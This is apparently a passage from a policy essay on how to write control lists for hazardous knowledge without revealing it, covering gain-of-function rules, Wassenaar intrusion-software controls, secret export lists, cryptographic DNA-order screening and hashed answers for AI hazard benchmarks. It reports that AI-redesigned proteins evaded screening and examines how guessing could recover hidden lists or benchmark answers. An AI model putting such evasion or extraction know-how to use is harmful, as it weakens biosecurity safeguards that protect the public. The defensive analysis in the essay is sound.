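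Even specialists disagree about the effects. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, describes a test in which three biodefence professionals, each with more than 15 years' experience, assessed 22 papers on viruses. They agreed that nine described dangerous research and six did not, but they split on the other seven. The blogger has worked with several authors of the paper reporting the test, although the result does not favour the criteria they recommend. The 22 papers were a small, selected group, so the rate of disagreement over ordinary grant proposals may be quite different.

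The three reviewers could read finished papers, but a scientist applying for money must certify in writing, before doing the experiment, whether it will meet the definition. Research has "potential" only if experts would expect the result with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely, but it gives no percentage, which leaves a wide range of likelihoods open to interpretation. If a dangerous result appears unexpectedly, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

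These penalties give scientists a reason to avoid doubtful projects, including some that are safe. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes Lipsitch, who supports tighter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research generally. These are early reactions, and much will depend on the guidance that funding agencies must give research institutions. One passage of the policy gives the agencies 120 days, until November 2026, while another gives departments and agencies 180 days.

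Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, defends the flexible wording and welcomes separate review for doubtful cases because no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do. But flexible wording is useful only if people apply it consistently, and Godbold and colleagues cite reports that NIH's policy office and NIH-funded researchers have struggled to do so.

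More precise criteria might help. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls for defined, objective criteria that agencies would apply openly. Godbold and colleagues propose classifying genes by what they do to a host, so that reviewers can compare a planned experiment with known effects. Both proposals would probably make decisions more consistent. However, a detailed public catalogue of genes and their harmful functions would give attackers far more information than the seven outcomes do, and adding detail to help reviewers could also help attackers.

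Better definitions would also leave some disputes unresolved. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by former members of the national advisory board that the 2004 committee had recommended, argues that informed people often disagree about these experiments because they value the risks and benefits differently. The 2026 policy allows the same disagreement, since a footnote tells readers to weigh a project's possible medical benefits against its harms. Two reviewers could predict the same result and still disagree about whether the government should fund the work.

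### The entry on intrusion software

Wassenaar members had similar trouble when they tried to control hacking tools by their effects. In 2013 they agreed on controls related to "intrusion software". The definition covered software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that it would run instructions from outside. The text didn't describe any particular flaw or explain how to exploit one.

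The members controlled the systems for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Just Security explains that they aimed to regulate commercial surveillance products such as FinFisher while leaving out things like self-updating programs and information about vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). The negotiators probably thought the distinction between the delivery system and the software it delivers was clear, but Just Security argued that the text did not make it clear enough for security companies.

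Defenders objected because they use many of the same techniques as attackers. Security companies, including Symantec and FireEye, said the definition covered legitimate products that protect a system by altering how its code runs, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The control on development technology also covered the working demonstrations researchers use to show that a flaw is real. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) adds that the old wording could have hindered defenders who share the tools used to control networks of hijacked computers (botnets).

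The exemption for public information did not solve the problem. A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maker, who can then fix it before attackers learn about it. Because the report is unpublished, sending it to a maker abroad may require a licence. The researcher could avoid the licence by publishing the flaw for everyone, including attackers. The exemption, which was meant to spare harmless information, therefore encouraged the more dangerous kind of disclosure.

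These objections became a political problem in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the controls into American law. WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) reports a "deluge" of comments from companies and civil society. Many warned that the controls' wording was too broad and would discourage research that protects computers. The department withdrew the proposal, and the US government went back to the other Wassenaar members to change the text.

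In December 2017 the members agreed on the main repair, an exemption for technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reports that they added notes defining these activities. Disclosure means sharing or analysing a flaw with those responsible for fixing it, and incident response means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the description of the controlled systems and exempted certain tools for authorised software updates.

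The exemptions for disclosure and incident response depend on purpose, as the general purpose criterion does. They cover a researcher who sends a demonstration of a flaw to the company that will fix it, but not a researcher who sells the same file to a broker who supplies spies. The exemptions give attackers no technical help because they describe why people exchange the information, not what it contains.

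Officials and researchers mostly welcomed the change. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, wrote in The Hill that it prevented unintended consequences for the defence of the internet. She told CyberScoop that people working on disclosure or incident response would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad. Her judgement carries weight because she knows the work, but she was assessing a text she had helped to negotiate.

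A company still has to decide whether its activity fits the exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), its guidance on the American rule, include a question about how to classify development technology exported for disclosure or incident response. A large software company can ask its lawyers, but an independent researcher who finds a flaw may not have any. The exemption helps that researcher only if they can easily understand the rules before sending the report.

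### Who has to interpret an effect

When drafters describe an effect, they leave much of the technical work to the people who must follow the rule. The intrusion-software entry didn't have to list hacking techniques, but every security company had to work out whether its products fell within the definition. The 2026 research policy avoids naming methods by having laboratories predict results. Defining a dangerous AI system by the uplift it gives users would put a similar burden on developers, who would need to know what people could do without the system.

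In return, effect-based rules need updating less often. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updates to entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and the removal of entries for some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty also needed an amendment to cover Novichoks, whereas the treaty's general purpose criterion has covered new poisons without amendment since the treaty took effect in 1997.

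The chemical treaty avoids some of this trade-off by using both methods. The criterion defines what is illegal, and the schedules list what companies must declare and inspectors must count. The 2012 research policy also used both, but it required oversight only for work that met both tests. It therefore did not cover work with an agent outside the 15 listed, even if the result was dangerous. Drafters who add a list of things to an effect-based rule must decide whether the list only helps people apply the rule or also limits what the rule covers.

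## Keeping part of the list secret

A list that only helps people apply a rule does not have to be public. Drafters can publish the rule and move the list's revealing details into a restricted annex that only authorised readers may see. Governments have tried this with technologies, embargoed goods and nuclear facts, and some began by keeping the whole list secret.

### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

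The US Defense Department drew up its Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980 because a 1979 law required it to identify technologies whose export would significantly advance another country's military. The department kept the list secret for four years, then published it on 15 November 1984. *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs* (Halloran, 1984) quotes an accompanying memorandum, which admitted that secrecy had "hindered the utility and application" of the list and raised "unjustified fears in the academic world" about how much it covered.

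The academics had some reason to worry. The department had recently issued a directive against releasing information about militarily critical technologies that officials thought the Soviet military could use, even if the information had been available before. A scientist who couldn't see the list couldn't tell whether the directive affected a few weapons laboratories or much of the engineering faculty.

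The published version had 20 categories of know-how, from semiconductors to undersea systems, and already named artificial intelligence among the specific items. Other parts covered equipment, materials and technical data. The department left out technology for cryptographic systems and nuclear power, although it still restricted both. It also removed the military reason for listing each item, so a reader could learn that the Pentagon cared about special paints for satellites, but not what advantage it hoped to protect.

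Removing the reasons probably protected more than removing the two subjects, since people could guess without an official list that codes and nuclear technology were sensitive. But removing the reasons also made the list harder to use. An engineer whose product nearly matches an entry can often tell whether it is covered from the entry's purpose, which the public text didn't explain.

GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), an audit for Congress, gives 1980 as the year the list was first published. Halloran's report from the day of the release shows that the list didn't become public until 1984, so GAO may mean the year it first circulated inside the government.

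The early secrecy did less damage than it might have because the list was never a law. GAO describes it as the Defense Department's advice on what other lists should control. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), officials started from it when they revised the Commerce Department's export list and drafted American proposals for the allied embargo. Exporters could read the Commerce Department's list, which they had to obey, and the secret list showed what officials might want to add to the public one.

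### Public, restricted and classified versions

The department later produced the list in two versions, one public and one open only to users registered with its technical information centre, according to a 2004 copy of DTIC's *Militarily Critical Technologies List* page. By GAO's count, the list had grown to more than 500 datasheets, on which experts from government, industry and universities set out the values at which a technology became militarily critical.

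Even so, the officials who decided on export licences didn't use the list. The Commerce Department had complained as early as 1982 that it was not specific enough for licensing decisions, and GAO heard the same complaint 30 years later from officials in three departments. Commerce officials thought that a more useful list might have to be partly classified. Officials who protect American weapons from tampering also said they needed more detail about the critical values, and that adding it would make the list classified. Registration had let more people read the list than classification would, but it was still too general for licensing.

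The Defense Department's export control office relied instead on its own 50 engineers and their contacts, whose knowledge of a technology was more current than any printed list. An official from the list's own programme objected that this informal method left no record of decisions and did not ensure objective criteria or repeatable results. A secret list at least gives officials the same text to work from.

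Other users needed less detail. The agency that tracked foreign spying on defence companies used the list to sort the technologies spies were after, and broad categories were enough for that.

The arrangement ended because the programme's budget fell from $4 million to about $1.5 million. The department stopped updating the list in 2011, and that March officials took the public version offline because they feared that people would base decisions on outdated content. They left the restricted version online, although it was also outdated, with a warning against using it for decisions about technology.

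GAO later found that the department had still not finished evaluating the list or its possible replacements. Congress then ordered a new list of critical technologies in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* urged the department to decide how to communicate the new list to the agencies that need it.

### The embargo list that anyone could work out

Western governments were less successful at hiding their joint embargo against the communist countries. They negotiated it in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in 1950 without a treaty. CoCom agreed on three lists, for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and each member applied them through its own law.

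The secrecy of the joint lists failed at that last step. The CIA's inventory, *List of Export Control Lists (U.S., U.K. and International)* (1956), gives the classification of each document. CoCom's lists of August 1954 were Secret. In October Britain issued an unclassified list of goods controlled for strategic reasons, which according to the inventory corresponded to CoCom's lists of goods under embargo and under quantity limits. The next year Britain updated its public list to match CoCom's amendments. American officials meanwhile classified a table that matched the secret lists with the numbers on the public American one, presumably because it would have saved a Soviet reader some work, though anyone with patience could make such a table.

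By 1979 the CoCom list was easy to infer. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in a study for the US Congress, described it as virtually identical to the national lists that some members published. The American list marked the items that the United States controlled alone, so a reader could strike those out and be left with CoCom's. Two researchers had used national lists and private interviews to estimate the number of embargoed items at 86 in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 149 in March 1976.

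If the list was so easy to reconstruct, secrecy must have served some other purpose. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reports a suggestion that publicity might have forced some members to leave CoCom, either because of pressure at home or because its controls conflicted with their domestic laws. Secrecy would then have protected governments from their own voters and courts, which is a reason to keep the organisation quiet but is unrelated to technical danger. Drafters who want a restricted annex should be clear about whether it is meant to protect dangerous technical information or to shield governments from political and legal challenges.

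Inside the committee, members could still check one another. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to request an exception at a weekly meeting in Paris, where decisions were unanimous. Because of these exceptions, the list alone was not a full guide to what members could sell. The United States had a reputation as the strictest member, yet it received 500 of the 1,035 exceptions that CoCom approved in 1978, partly because of its lead in computers. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the same goods and cooperated informally, had no seat at the meetings.

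### Guides that are secret because of what they name

A classification guide works like a control list for facts. Officials and contractors use it to look up which facts about a project are secret, at what level and for how long. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) reported that about 5,000 people in the US Energy Department and its contractors had authority to classify documents, with some 880 detailed guides to help them. Some volumes of the department's main guide were themselves classified.

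The Department of Defense's *DoD 5200.1-H* (1999), a handbook for people who write classification guides, illustrates the reason with an invented example. American aircraft have permission to fly over certain European countries. Country Y has warned that publicity would seriously damage relations, so one line of the guide classifies the overflights of Y as Secret. But anyone who reads that line learns that American aircraft fly over Y, so the guide has to be Secret too.

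Most entries on an export control list can be published without revealing a secret. An entry for a rugged computer, for example, doesn't reveal that any particular government owns one, and everybody knows that such computers exist. Publishing an entry becomes a problem when the item's existence is secret, as with Novichoks in the 1990s.

Thresholds cause similar trouble in a guide. The handbook advises writers to name the kind of performance that is secret and normally leave out the figure. If the guide has to state a limit beyond which information becomes secret, the statement itself may need classifying. For example, the handbook's sample guide leaves a heat sensor's resolution unclassified above 0.25 °C, so a reader can infer roughly where the sensitive performance begins.

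Other lines in the sample handle this better. An aircraft's maximum altitude is Confidential and its top speed is Secret, but anyone may say that it flies "in excess of 50,000 feet" and is supersonic. A control list can similarly publish a round figure, though this has the same weakness as the margins on nuclear equipment.

The handbook also recommends listing some facts that are not secret, so that users can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. This is sensible for a restricted document, but in a public one, a long list of harmless facts about a subject would show outsiders where information has been left out.

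The Defense Department leaves some projects' guides out of its index because even their titles give too much away. The secrecy can also last for decades. *Weapons Classification Guide* (Greenewald, 2015) contains a guide dated April 1960 that the government had released with much of the text still classified.

Such secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to object. The National Research Council described a concern that much of the knowledge of where the boundary lay between secret and public nuclear information was "in itself classified". It welcomed the draft public guidelines that the Energy Department had released in June 1994, and wanted the final version to explain why each area remained secret. The Pentagon had cut such explanations from its technology list ten years earlier. They would help people argue with the policy and spare them from requesting documents they could never get. The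 explanations need not be technical. The department could say of a whole subject, "This would help a country without nuclear weapons to build one", without pointing to any particular fact in it.

### Releasing only "the fact that"

Officials can also declassify information one statement at a time. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions*, a compilation of such changes since 1946, defines a declassification action as a change of policy that makes a specific fact or concept unclassified. The notices often begin with the words "fact that", which lets officials confirm one statement while keeping the information around it secret.

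By 1995, for example, the Energy Department had declassified the full list of past American nuclear tests, according to the National Research Council, but had not agreed with the Defense Department on releasing the yields, or explosive power, of those after 1962. A historian could therefore write that a later test had taken place, but an official who added its yield might still be disclosing a secret. Another notice, in an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists, concerns the strategic warheads deployed on a single day, 31 December 2003.

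Even a short statement can reveal something valuable. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed that a weapon based on nuclear fission could work, so other governments could invest in one without fearing that the idea was mistaken. This is a clear example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and withholding the design does not reduce it. Publishing a fact without its details suits facts that are useful to the public and give little help on their own. It is much less safe when the main uncertainty is whether something can be done at all.

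A collection of such facts may also be worth more than each one separately. The eighth and last edition of the Energy Department's compilation, dated January 2002, had 169 pages. The department marked it "Official Use Only" and did not publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*. The federation obtained the compilation through a freedom of information request. The facts it listed as declassified were no longer secret, but the department may have worried about giving readers all of them in one place, although earlier editions had already been public.

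The same question arises when a secret leaks. The National Research Council described both sides of an argument over whether weapons information already in print should stay classified. Some people saw no point in it. Others replied that a fact "available" to an expert who understands its importance may not be available to a less capable weapon-builder, and that declassifying the fact would confirm it. The council concluded that prior publication should count for a lot but should not decide the matter. That seems right for control lists too, given what official confirmation added in the case of Novichoks.

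### What a memo from Kabul can show

The best-known evidence that publicity can attract an attacker comes from al-Qaeda. In late 2001 the reporter Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that members of the group had used, and described its contents in *The Atlantic* in 2004. One file was a memo from April 1999 by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that such weapons were simple to make from available materials.

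This is unusually direct evidence of the attention hazard, which is often a matter of conjecture. A senior figure privately told a colleague that an idea had come from public warnings issued by the people he wanted to attack.

But the memo is one man's account of one group. Al-Zawahiri was trying to interest a colleague in the project, and saying that the enemy feared these weapons helped his case, whether or not it was the full history. The group might also have found the idea without the warnings, since newspapers around the world had covered the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. We also can't learn from the memo how many other groups heard the same warnings and did nothing, because people rarely write memos about ideas they ignored.

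The memo is even weaker as evidence against control lists. The repeated claim that the weapons were easy to make caught al-Zawahiri's attention. He did not complain that he lacked names or say that a list had supplied them. Control-list entries do not include that claim, and a licence requirement may even give the impression that the materials are hard to get. The memo is a good reason for officials to avoid speeches about how simple an attack would be. Drafters can also conclude from it that entries should not mention how easy a weapon is to make, and that the press release matters as much as the entry.

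Al-Qaeda set up a small biological weapons programme after the memo, but investigators found no sign that it had produced a usable weapon before the American invasion of Afghanistan ended the work.

### Obeying a rule that nobody can read

Secrecy harms people who are trying to comply, because a company cannot apply for a licence it doesn't know it needs. If officials punish it anyway, they are punishing it for breaking a rule it could not have known about. The principle behind the Heinrich ruling, that an unpublished annex cannot bind individuals, also limits what a restricted annex can do.

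American nuclear law comes close to this. The Energy Department treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "born classified", a phrase the National Research Council reports. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no government helped produce it. A private physicist could therefore create secret information without realising it, and the guide she would need to check might itself be secret. The statute is public, so she has some warning, but its definition is so broad that it gives her little idea of where the danger starts.

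Outdated lists create a milder form of the same problem. Scientists at defence research centres used the Militarily Critical Technologies List to judge what they could publish. GAO warned that they might disclose something too new to be on the list and could face fines or other penalties.

A secret list is easier to defend when it instructs only officials. The Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's *Patent Security Category Review List* (1971), originally classified Confidential, set out the categories of inventions that the Patent Office should show to defence agencies. Inventors couldn't read the list, but they had no duty to keep an invention secret until an agency wanted it kept secret and the government sent them an order. The European Union's catch-all control works similarly when officials write to a company about a particular shipment.

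A restricted annex can follow either model. The public entry can state the duty in general words that already cover the item, while the annex gives officials examples to look for, much as the enrichment annex clarifies the nuclear Trigger List. Alternatively, officials can notify each affected company by letter. Both approaches have drawbacks. General words may be too vague to be a useful warning, and officials can write only to companies they have already noticed. Drafters cannot fairly use the annex to add items that a careful reader of the public text would think were free to export.

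If a secret annex binds only the members of a group, they can check that the others enforce it, as CoCom's members did. But countries outside the group cannot copy it, and nobody outside can tell whether a shipment was refused because of the annex or to protect a local manufacturer. Under a treaty open to all countries, every member would need the annex to apply it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has more than 190 members. A document held by that many governments will not stay secret for long, and the governments that most worry the drafter would be among those holding it.

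### Access for people with a reason to know

Drafters can share a detail with vetted people outside government without publishing it. The nuclear system requires both a security clearance and a "need to know" the specific information. The National Research Council also wanted to use clearances to bring in critics, so it proposed a board of outside experts who would see the secret material, advise the Energy Department on what to release, and be free to publish their recommendations. The public would still have to trust the board, but that is easier than trusting the officials whose decisions are in dispute.

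In a recent case from biology, a private organisation is in charge of the checking. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each request with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. They had used AI software to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, and some of the screening programs missed many of the altered versions. Before publication, they worked with the programs' makers to update the software, which then caught far more of the altered versions, though not all.

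Publishing the redesigned sequences would have let other scientists check the result, but it would also have given attackers a collection of sequences chosen to test the weaknesses of the screening. The team therefore published the finding and placed the sensitive data with a third party, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Researchers who want the data must apply to that organization and explain who they are and what they intend to do. The most hazardous material is in a separate tier.

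The public paper resembles a "fact that" notice. Everyone can learn that the screening had a gap and that its makers have narrowed it, and a screening company can apply for the examples it needs to test its own software. Because a third party handles the applications, a rival company doesn't have to ask Microsoft, the authors' employer, for permission. Readers who don't apply, or whom the reviewers refuse, have to take the result partly on trust. A skilled attacker may also be able to produce similar sequences without the data, in which case the restriction does little more than delay the attacker.

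The arrangement suits this case because few people need the data. Suppose that each authorised reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a document in a given year, independently of the others. With n readers, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 5% for 50 readers and more than 99% for 5,000, the number of people whom the Energy Department and its contractors trusted to classify documents. The rate is made up, and real organisations can limit how much each reader sees. Still, a customs service that needs every officer to recognise an item cannot rely on vetting alone. It would have to publish the entry, send doubtful shipments to a small office of cleared specialists, or use a cryptographic list that lets an officer check an item without reading the entries.

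Vetting also lets whoever runs the scheme decide who counts as legitimate. A large company with a compliance department will easily prove its good intentions, but a doctoral student in a country the reviewers distrust may struggle to, even if her work would improve the screening. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help her without revealing anything about the data.

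## Lists that can be checked but not read

A customs officer who checks a shipment against a control list needs only a yes or no answer. A government could in principle give that answer without showing anyone the list, and cryptographers have built a system that does this for DNA orders. The system starts from hashing, the method websites use to store passwords.

### Why hashing is not enough

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. A government could hash every name on a list of chemicals and publish only the results. An exporter would then hash the name of its own chemical, in an agreed format, and look for a match.

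The trouble is that anyone else can hash guesses. Suppose a curious reader has a catalogue of 10⁸ known chemicals and a computer that tests 10⁶ of them a second (both figures are assumptions). The search takes

10⁸ ÷ 10⁶ = 100 seconds

and uncovers every listed chemical that is in the catalogue. Hashing protects a long random password because there are too many possibilities to try. Drafters mostly choose items that somebody has already catalogued.

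A reader could guess the DNA sequences on a list by testing stretches of published genomes. A virus with 30,000 bases, the letters of the genetic code, contains 29,971 overlapping stretches of 30, which the computer could test at the same speed in 0.03 seconds. Without published genomes to narrow the search, the reader would have to try all 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible stretches of that length, which would take more than 36,000 years.

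Mixing a secret key into the hash doesn't help if the user needs the key to make the comparison, because the user could then run the same search.

Hashing also works only for exact matches, since changing one character of the input changes the whole hash. A threshold such as "above 85 °C" has no single text to hash. A family entry would need a hash for every member. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the 300 billion structures that Kelle counted in one Novichok family would fit on a few disks, at about 10 terabytes, but the family has no upper limit once structures with rings are included.

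### A check that needs a server's help

The way around the guessing problem is to keep the key on a server that helps users compute the hash without seeing what they are checking. Cryptographers call this method an oblivious pseudorandom function. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses it, called SecureDNA.

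In the simplest version, H(x) is the hash of an item x, written as a number in a system where raising to a power is easy but working out which power somebody used is not. The server holds a secret key k. It has already converted each listed item y into H(y)ᵏ and given users the results. A check then has four steps:

1. The user picks a random number r and sends the server H(x)ʳ.
2. The server raises this to the power k and returns H(x)ʳᵏ.
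3. The user removes r, by raising the reply to the power that undoes it, and is left with H(x)ᵏ.
4. The user looks for H(x)ᵏ among the converted entries.

In a small example, the system keeps only the remainder after division by 23, and H(x) = 3, r = 4 and k = 7. The user works out 3⁴ = 81 and sends the remainder, 12. The server raises 12 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 16. In this system, cubing undoes a fourth power, so the user cubes 16 and takes the remainder, 2. That is also the remainder of 3⁷, the keyed hash the user wanted. The user gets it without seeing the 7 or showing the server the 3. Anyone could find a key this small by trying a few powers, so real systems use far larger numbers.

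A reader with a catalogue now has to query the server for every guess. If the server answers 1,000 queries a day, checking all 10⁸ candidates takes 100,000 days, or about 274 years, instead of 100 seconds.

### What still leaks

The 274-year estimate is based on a reader who has no idea where to start. A reader with 1,000 good guesses can check them all in a day, and one with 100 accounts can check the whole catalogue in less than three years. Every answer reveals something, because the system has to tell users whether an item is listed.

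The limit also has to be high enough for legitimate screening, and DNA companies check far more than 1,000 items a day. Baum and colleagues consider a very large provider that screens 3 × 10¹¹ bases a year, or about 820 million a day, and each base starts roughly one new stretch to check. Anyone who could use that provider's allowance could check 10⁸ candidates in about three hours. Trying every possible stretch of 30 bases would still take nearly four million years, so the limit stops blind searches much better than informed ones.

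A stolen key is worse, because a thief who has both the key and the converted entries can test guesses without the server, and the search takes 100 seconds again. The operator can choose a new key and convert the list again, but can't recall copies of the old list. Keeping the converted entries on a second server is therefore safer than handing them out.

SecureDNA does this, and it also divides the key among several servers, a technique called secret sharing. In the example Baum and colleagues give, any three of five key servers can answer a query together, so the service keeps running if two break down. Two servers that collude learn nothing about the key, but three can reconstruct it. The system regularly replaces the shares, so a thief has to break into three servers between replacements.

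The operator of the server that holds the converted entries can't read them or the queries, but can see when two customers' orders contain the same stretch and which entries tend to match together. An operator who colluded with the people running enough of the key servers could recover both the orders and the list.

### How SecureDNA screens orders

A Swiss foundation runs SecureDNA and offers it free to companies that make DNA to order and to makers of benchtop machines that print DNA in the laboratory. The software cuts each order into overlapping windows of 30 or 42 bases. It also translates the order into protein and checks windows of 20 amino acids. The key servers help hash each window, the database server looks for matches, and the reply is "accepted", "alert" or "denied". For a typical order, this takes less time than loading a web page.

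The database covers the pathogens and toxins on the American, European, Chinese and Australia Group lists, and all viruses known to make people ill. Its curators add predicted variants so that exact matching can catch some altered sequences, and they remove any window that also occurs in harmless DNA. They therefore answer in advance the kind of question that the Australia Group's clause on genetic elements leaves to each laboratory.

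Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 67 million bases from over 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that providers in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. It denied 0.41% of the genes and flagged another 0.91% without denying them. The team found no random false alarms. Every denied gene came from a listed hazard or a close relative, and SecureDNA flagged none of the 6 million bases that customers had ordered for data storage.

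Whether there were "no false alarms" depends on how one counts viruses closely related to a hazard. Of the genes with a relevant match, 18% were denied because they came from such viruses. The team counts these denials as correct because nearly all of the viruses cause disease in people or animals and laboratories should have permission to work with them. Researchers studying a related virus that no law controls might disagree.

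The sample is also of little use for estimating how often the system misses a dangerous sequence, because almost nobody orders one. The team checked this separately, using sequences from every species on the American, European and Australia Group lists and some lightly altered ones, but the system's designers already knew about these hazards. The team expects proteins designed from scratch by software to gradually undermine the screening.

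A denial works like a licence requirement. A researcher with a good reason to order a listed sequence can ask the institution's biosafety officer for a digital exemption, which can be used only with a physical security key or a one-time code. The provider receives a signed, dated record of how many windows it screened and against which version of the database, so it can prove that it followed the rules without reading the list.

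### How much the hidden list hides

When Baum and colleagues wrote their paper, every hazard in the database was already public. If an order matched one, the system showed the customer which hazard it was. The design would let a scientist add a newly discovered threat without revealing it to the operators, but the team suggested considering this after outsiders had tried to break the system.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecureDNA's developers did not consider the secrecy of the hazard list especially important, partly because most of the hazards were already public. They cared more about keeping customers' orders secret, since those may contain trade secrets. Sherman and colleagues reply that a much simpler design would do if the list didn't need protecting.

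The small number of new hazards that few people know about is still worth hiding, and so is the choice of variants. There are too many variants to include them all, so someone who knew which ones the database covered could look for those it missed. The operators change the selection from time to time, so anything an attacker learns about it goes out of date.

Sherman and colleagues examined the software around the mathematics, not the mathematics itself. In version 1.0.8, the servers could not reliably verify who was contacting them. A corrupted server could pose as an honest DNA company and make queries that counted against that company's quota, which would weaken the limit on guessing. The analysts built a working demonstration but rated the risk as low, because the attacker would first have to corrupt a server and would gain little from the list. Version 1.1.0 fixes the flaw.

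SecureDNA's developers also said that their main defence against mass guessing is monitoring for unusual activity with non-public software, rather than the query limit. The 274-year calculation therefore describes what a strictly enforced limit could achieve. In practice, the list's protection depends partly on staff noticing unusual activity.

### The American rules on DNA orders

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that makes screening compulsory for some buyers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check every order of 50 or more bases with a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)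 has verified. They must also confirm their customers' identities, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy replaces an April 2024 framework that had already tied research funding to buying from suppliers that screen, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the older arrangement as a patchwork in which suppliers vouched for themselves. Under the new policy, NIST will test the suppliers.

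The rules call the sequences that the programs look for "sequences of concern". The government's notice in the Federal Register (2023) describes them by their effect, as ones that "may contribute to pathogenicity or harm if introduced into new genetic frameworks". A computer cannot apply that description to an order, so somebody has to turn it into a list of sequences. Under the new policy, NIST will maintain both the list and the algorithm. Under the 2024 framework, the definition was to widen from October 2026, after a group of officials had assessed the science, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

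This division of labour allows the detailed list to stay private. A supplier meets its screening duty by running every order through a verified program, even if its staff don't know what the program looks for. The published rule requires suppliers to screen, check customers and report, and they can do all of this without seeing any listed sequence.

The rule's other gaps are public. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers. He welcomed the policy but objected to its vague wording and 50-base minimum. SecureDNA's own minimum is 30 bases, so he has an interest in the lower figure as well as expertise. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted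 that NIST would have the money to do its part.

Privately funded buyers are also outside the policy, and bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to them. For now, a hostile buyer can learn from the published scope which purchases the rule doesn't cover. Monrad and colleagues (2026) work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, one of their goals for 2030 is to keep bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That is hard to combine with certification, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else can then work out which are not.

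### Test questions with hashed answers

A developer might want to test whether an AI model knows dangerous facts about biology or computer attacks, but publishing the test with its correct answers would reveal those facts to everyone. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes publishing the questions in plain text and the answers only as hashes. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the replies and counts how many match the published hashes.

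Experts write the questions and hash the answers before sending both to an auditor. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the answers, and collects hashed replies. The auditor then drops any question that too few experts answered or for which their hashes disagree. This lets the auditor check the quality of the test without learning the answers.

Because anyone can download the test, no server can limit the number of guesses. Bricman slows guessing by using a hash function that takes a lot of computing. With his suggested settings, one processor core computes about one hash a minute, so 10⁸ guesses would take 190 years on one core, or a week on 10,000 cores. Each answer is hashed together with its question, so work on one question can't be reused for another.

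These settings don't protect a question with few plausible answers. An attacker can find the answer to a yes-or-no question in two minutes. Bricman therefore asks for answers that are obscure but have only one correct form, such as the standard name of a chemical. That rules out most of what a developer would want to know about a model's practical help, since two correct but differently worded explanations will hardly ever have the same hash.

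Better AI models also weaken the protection. A model that can't answer a question reliably may still be able to rank the likely answers. If it cuts the candidates from 10⁸ to 1,000, one core can check them all in less than 17 hours, and a match shows for certain which one is right. Bricman replies that a model able to narrow the candidates that far already has part of the knowledge. That is fair, but the match still adds confirmation that the model couldn't provide, backed by the experts' authority.

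He finds that reporting only the total score doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker could change one answer and see whether the total changed.

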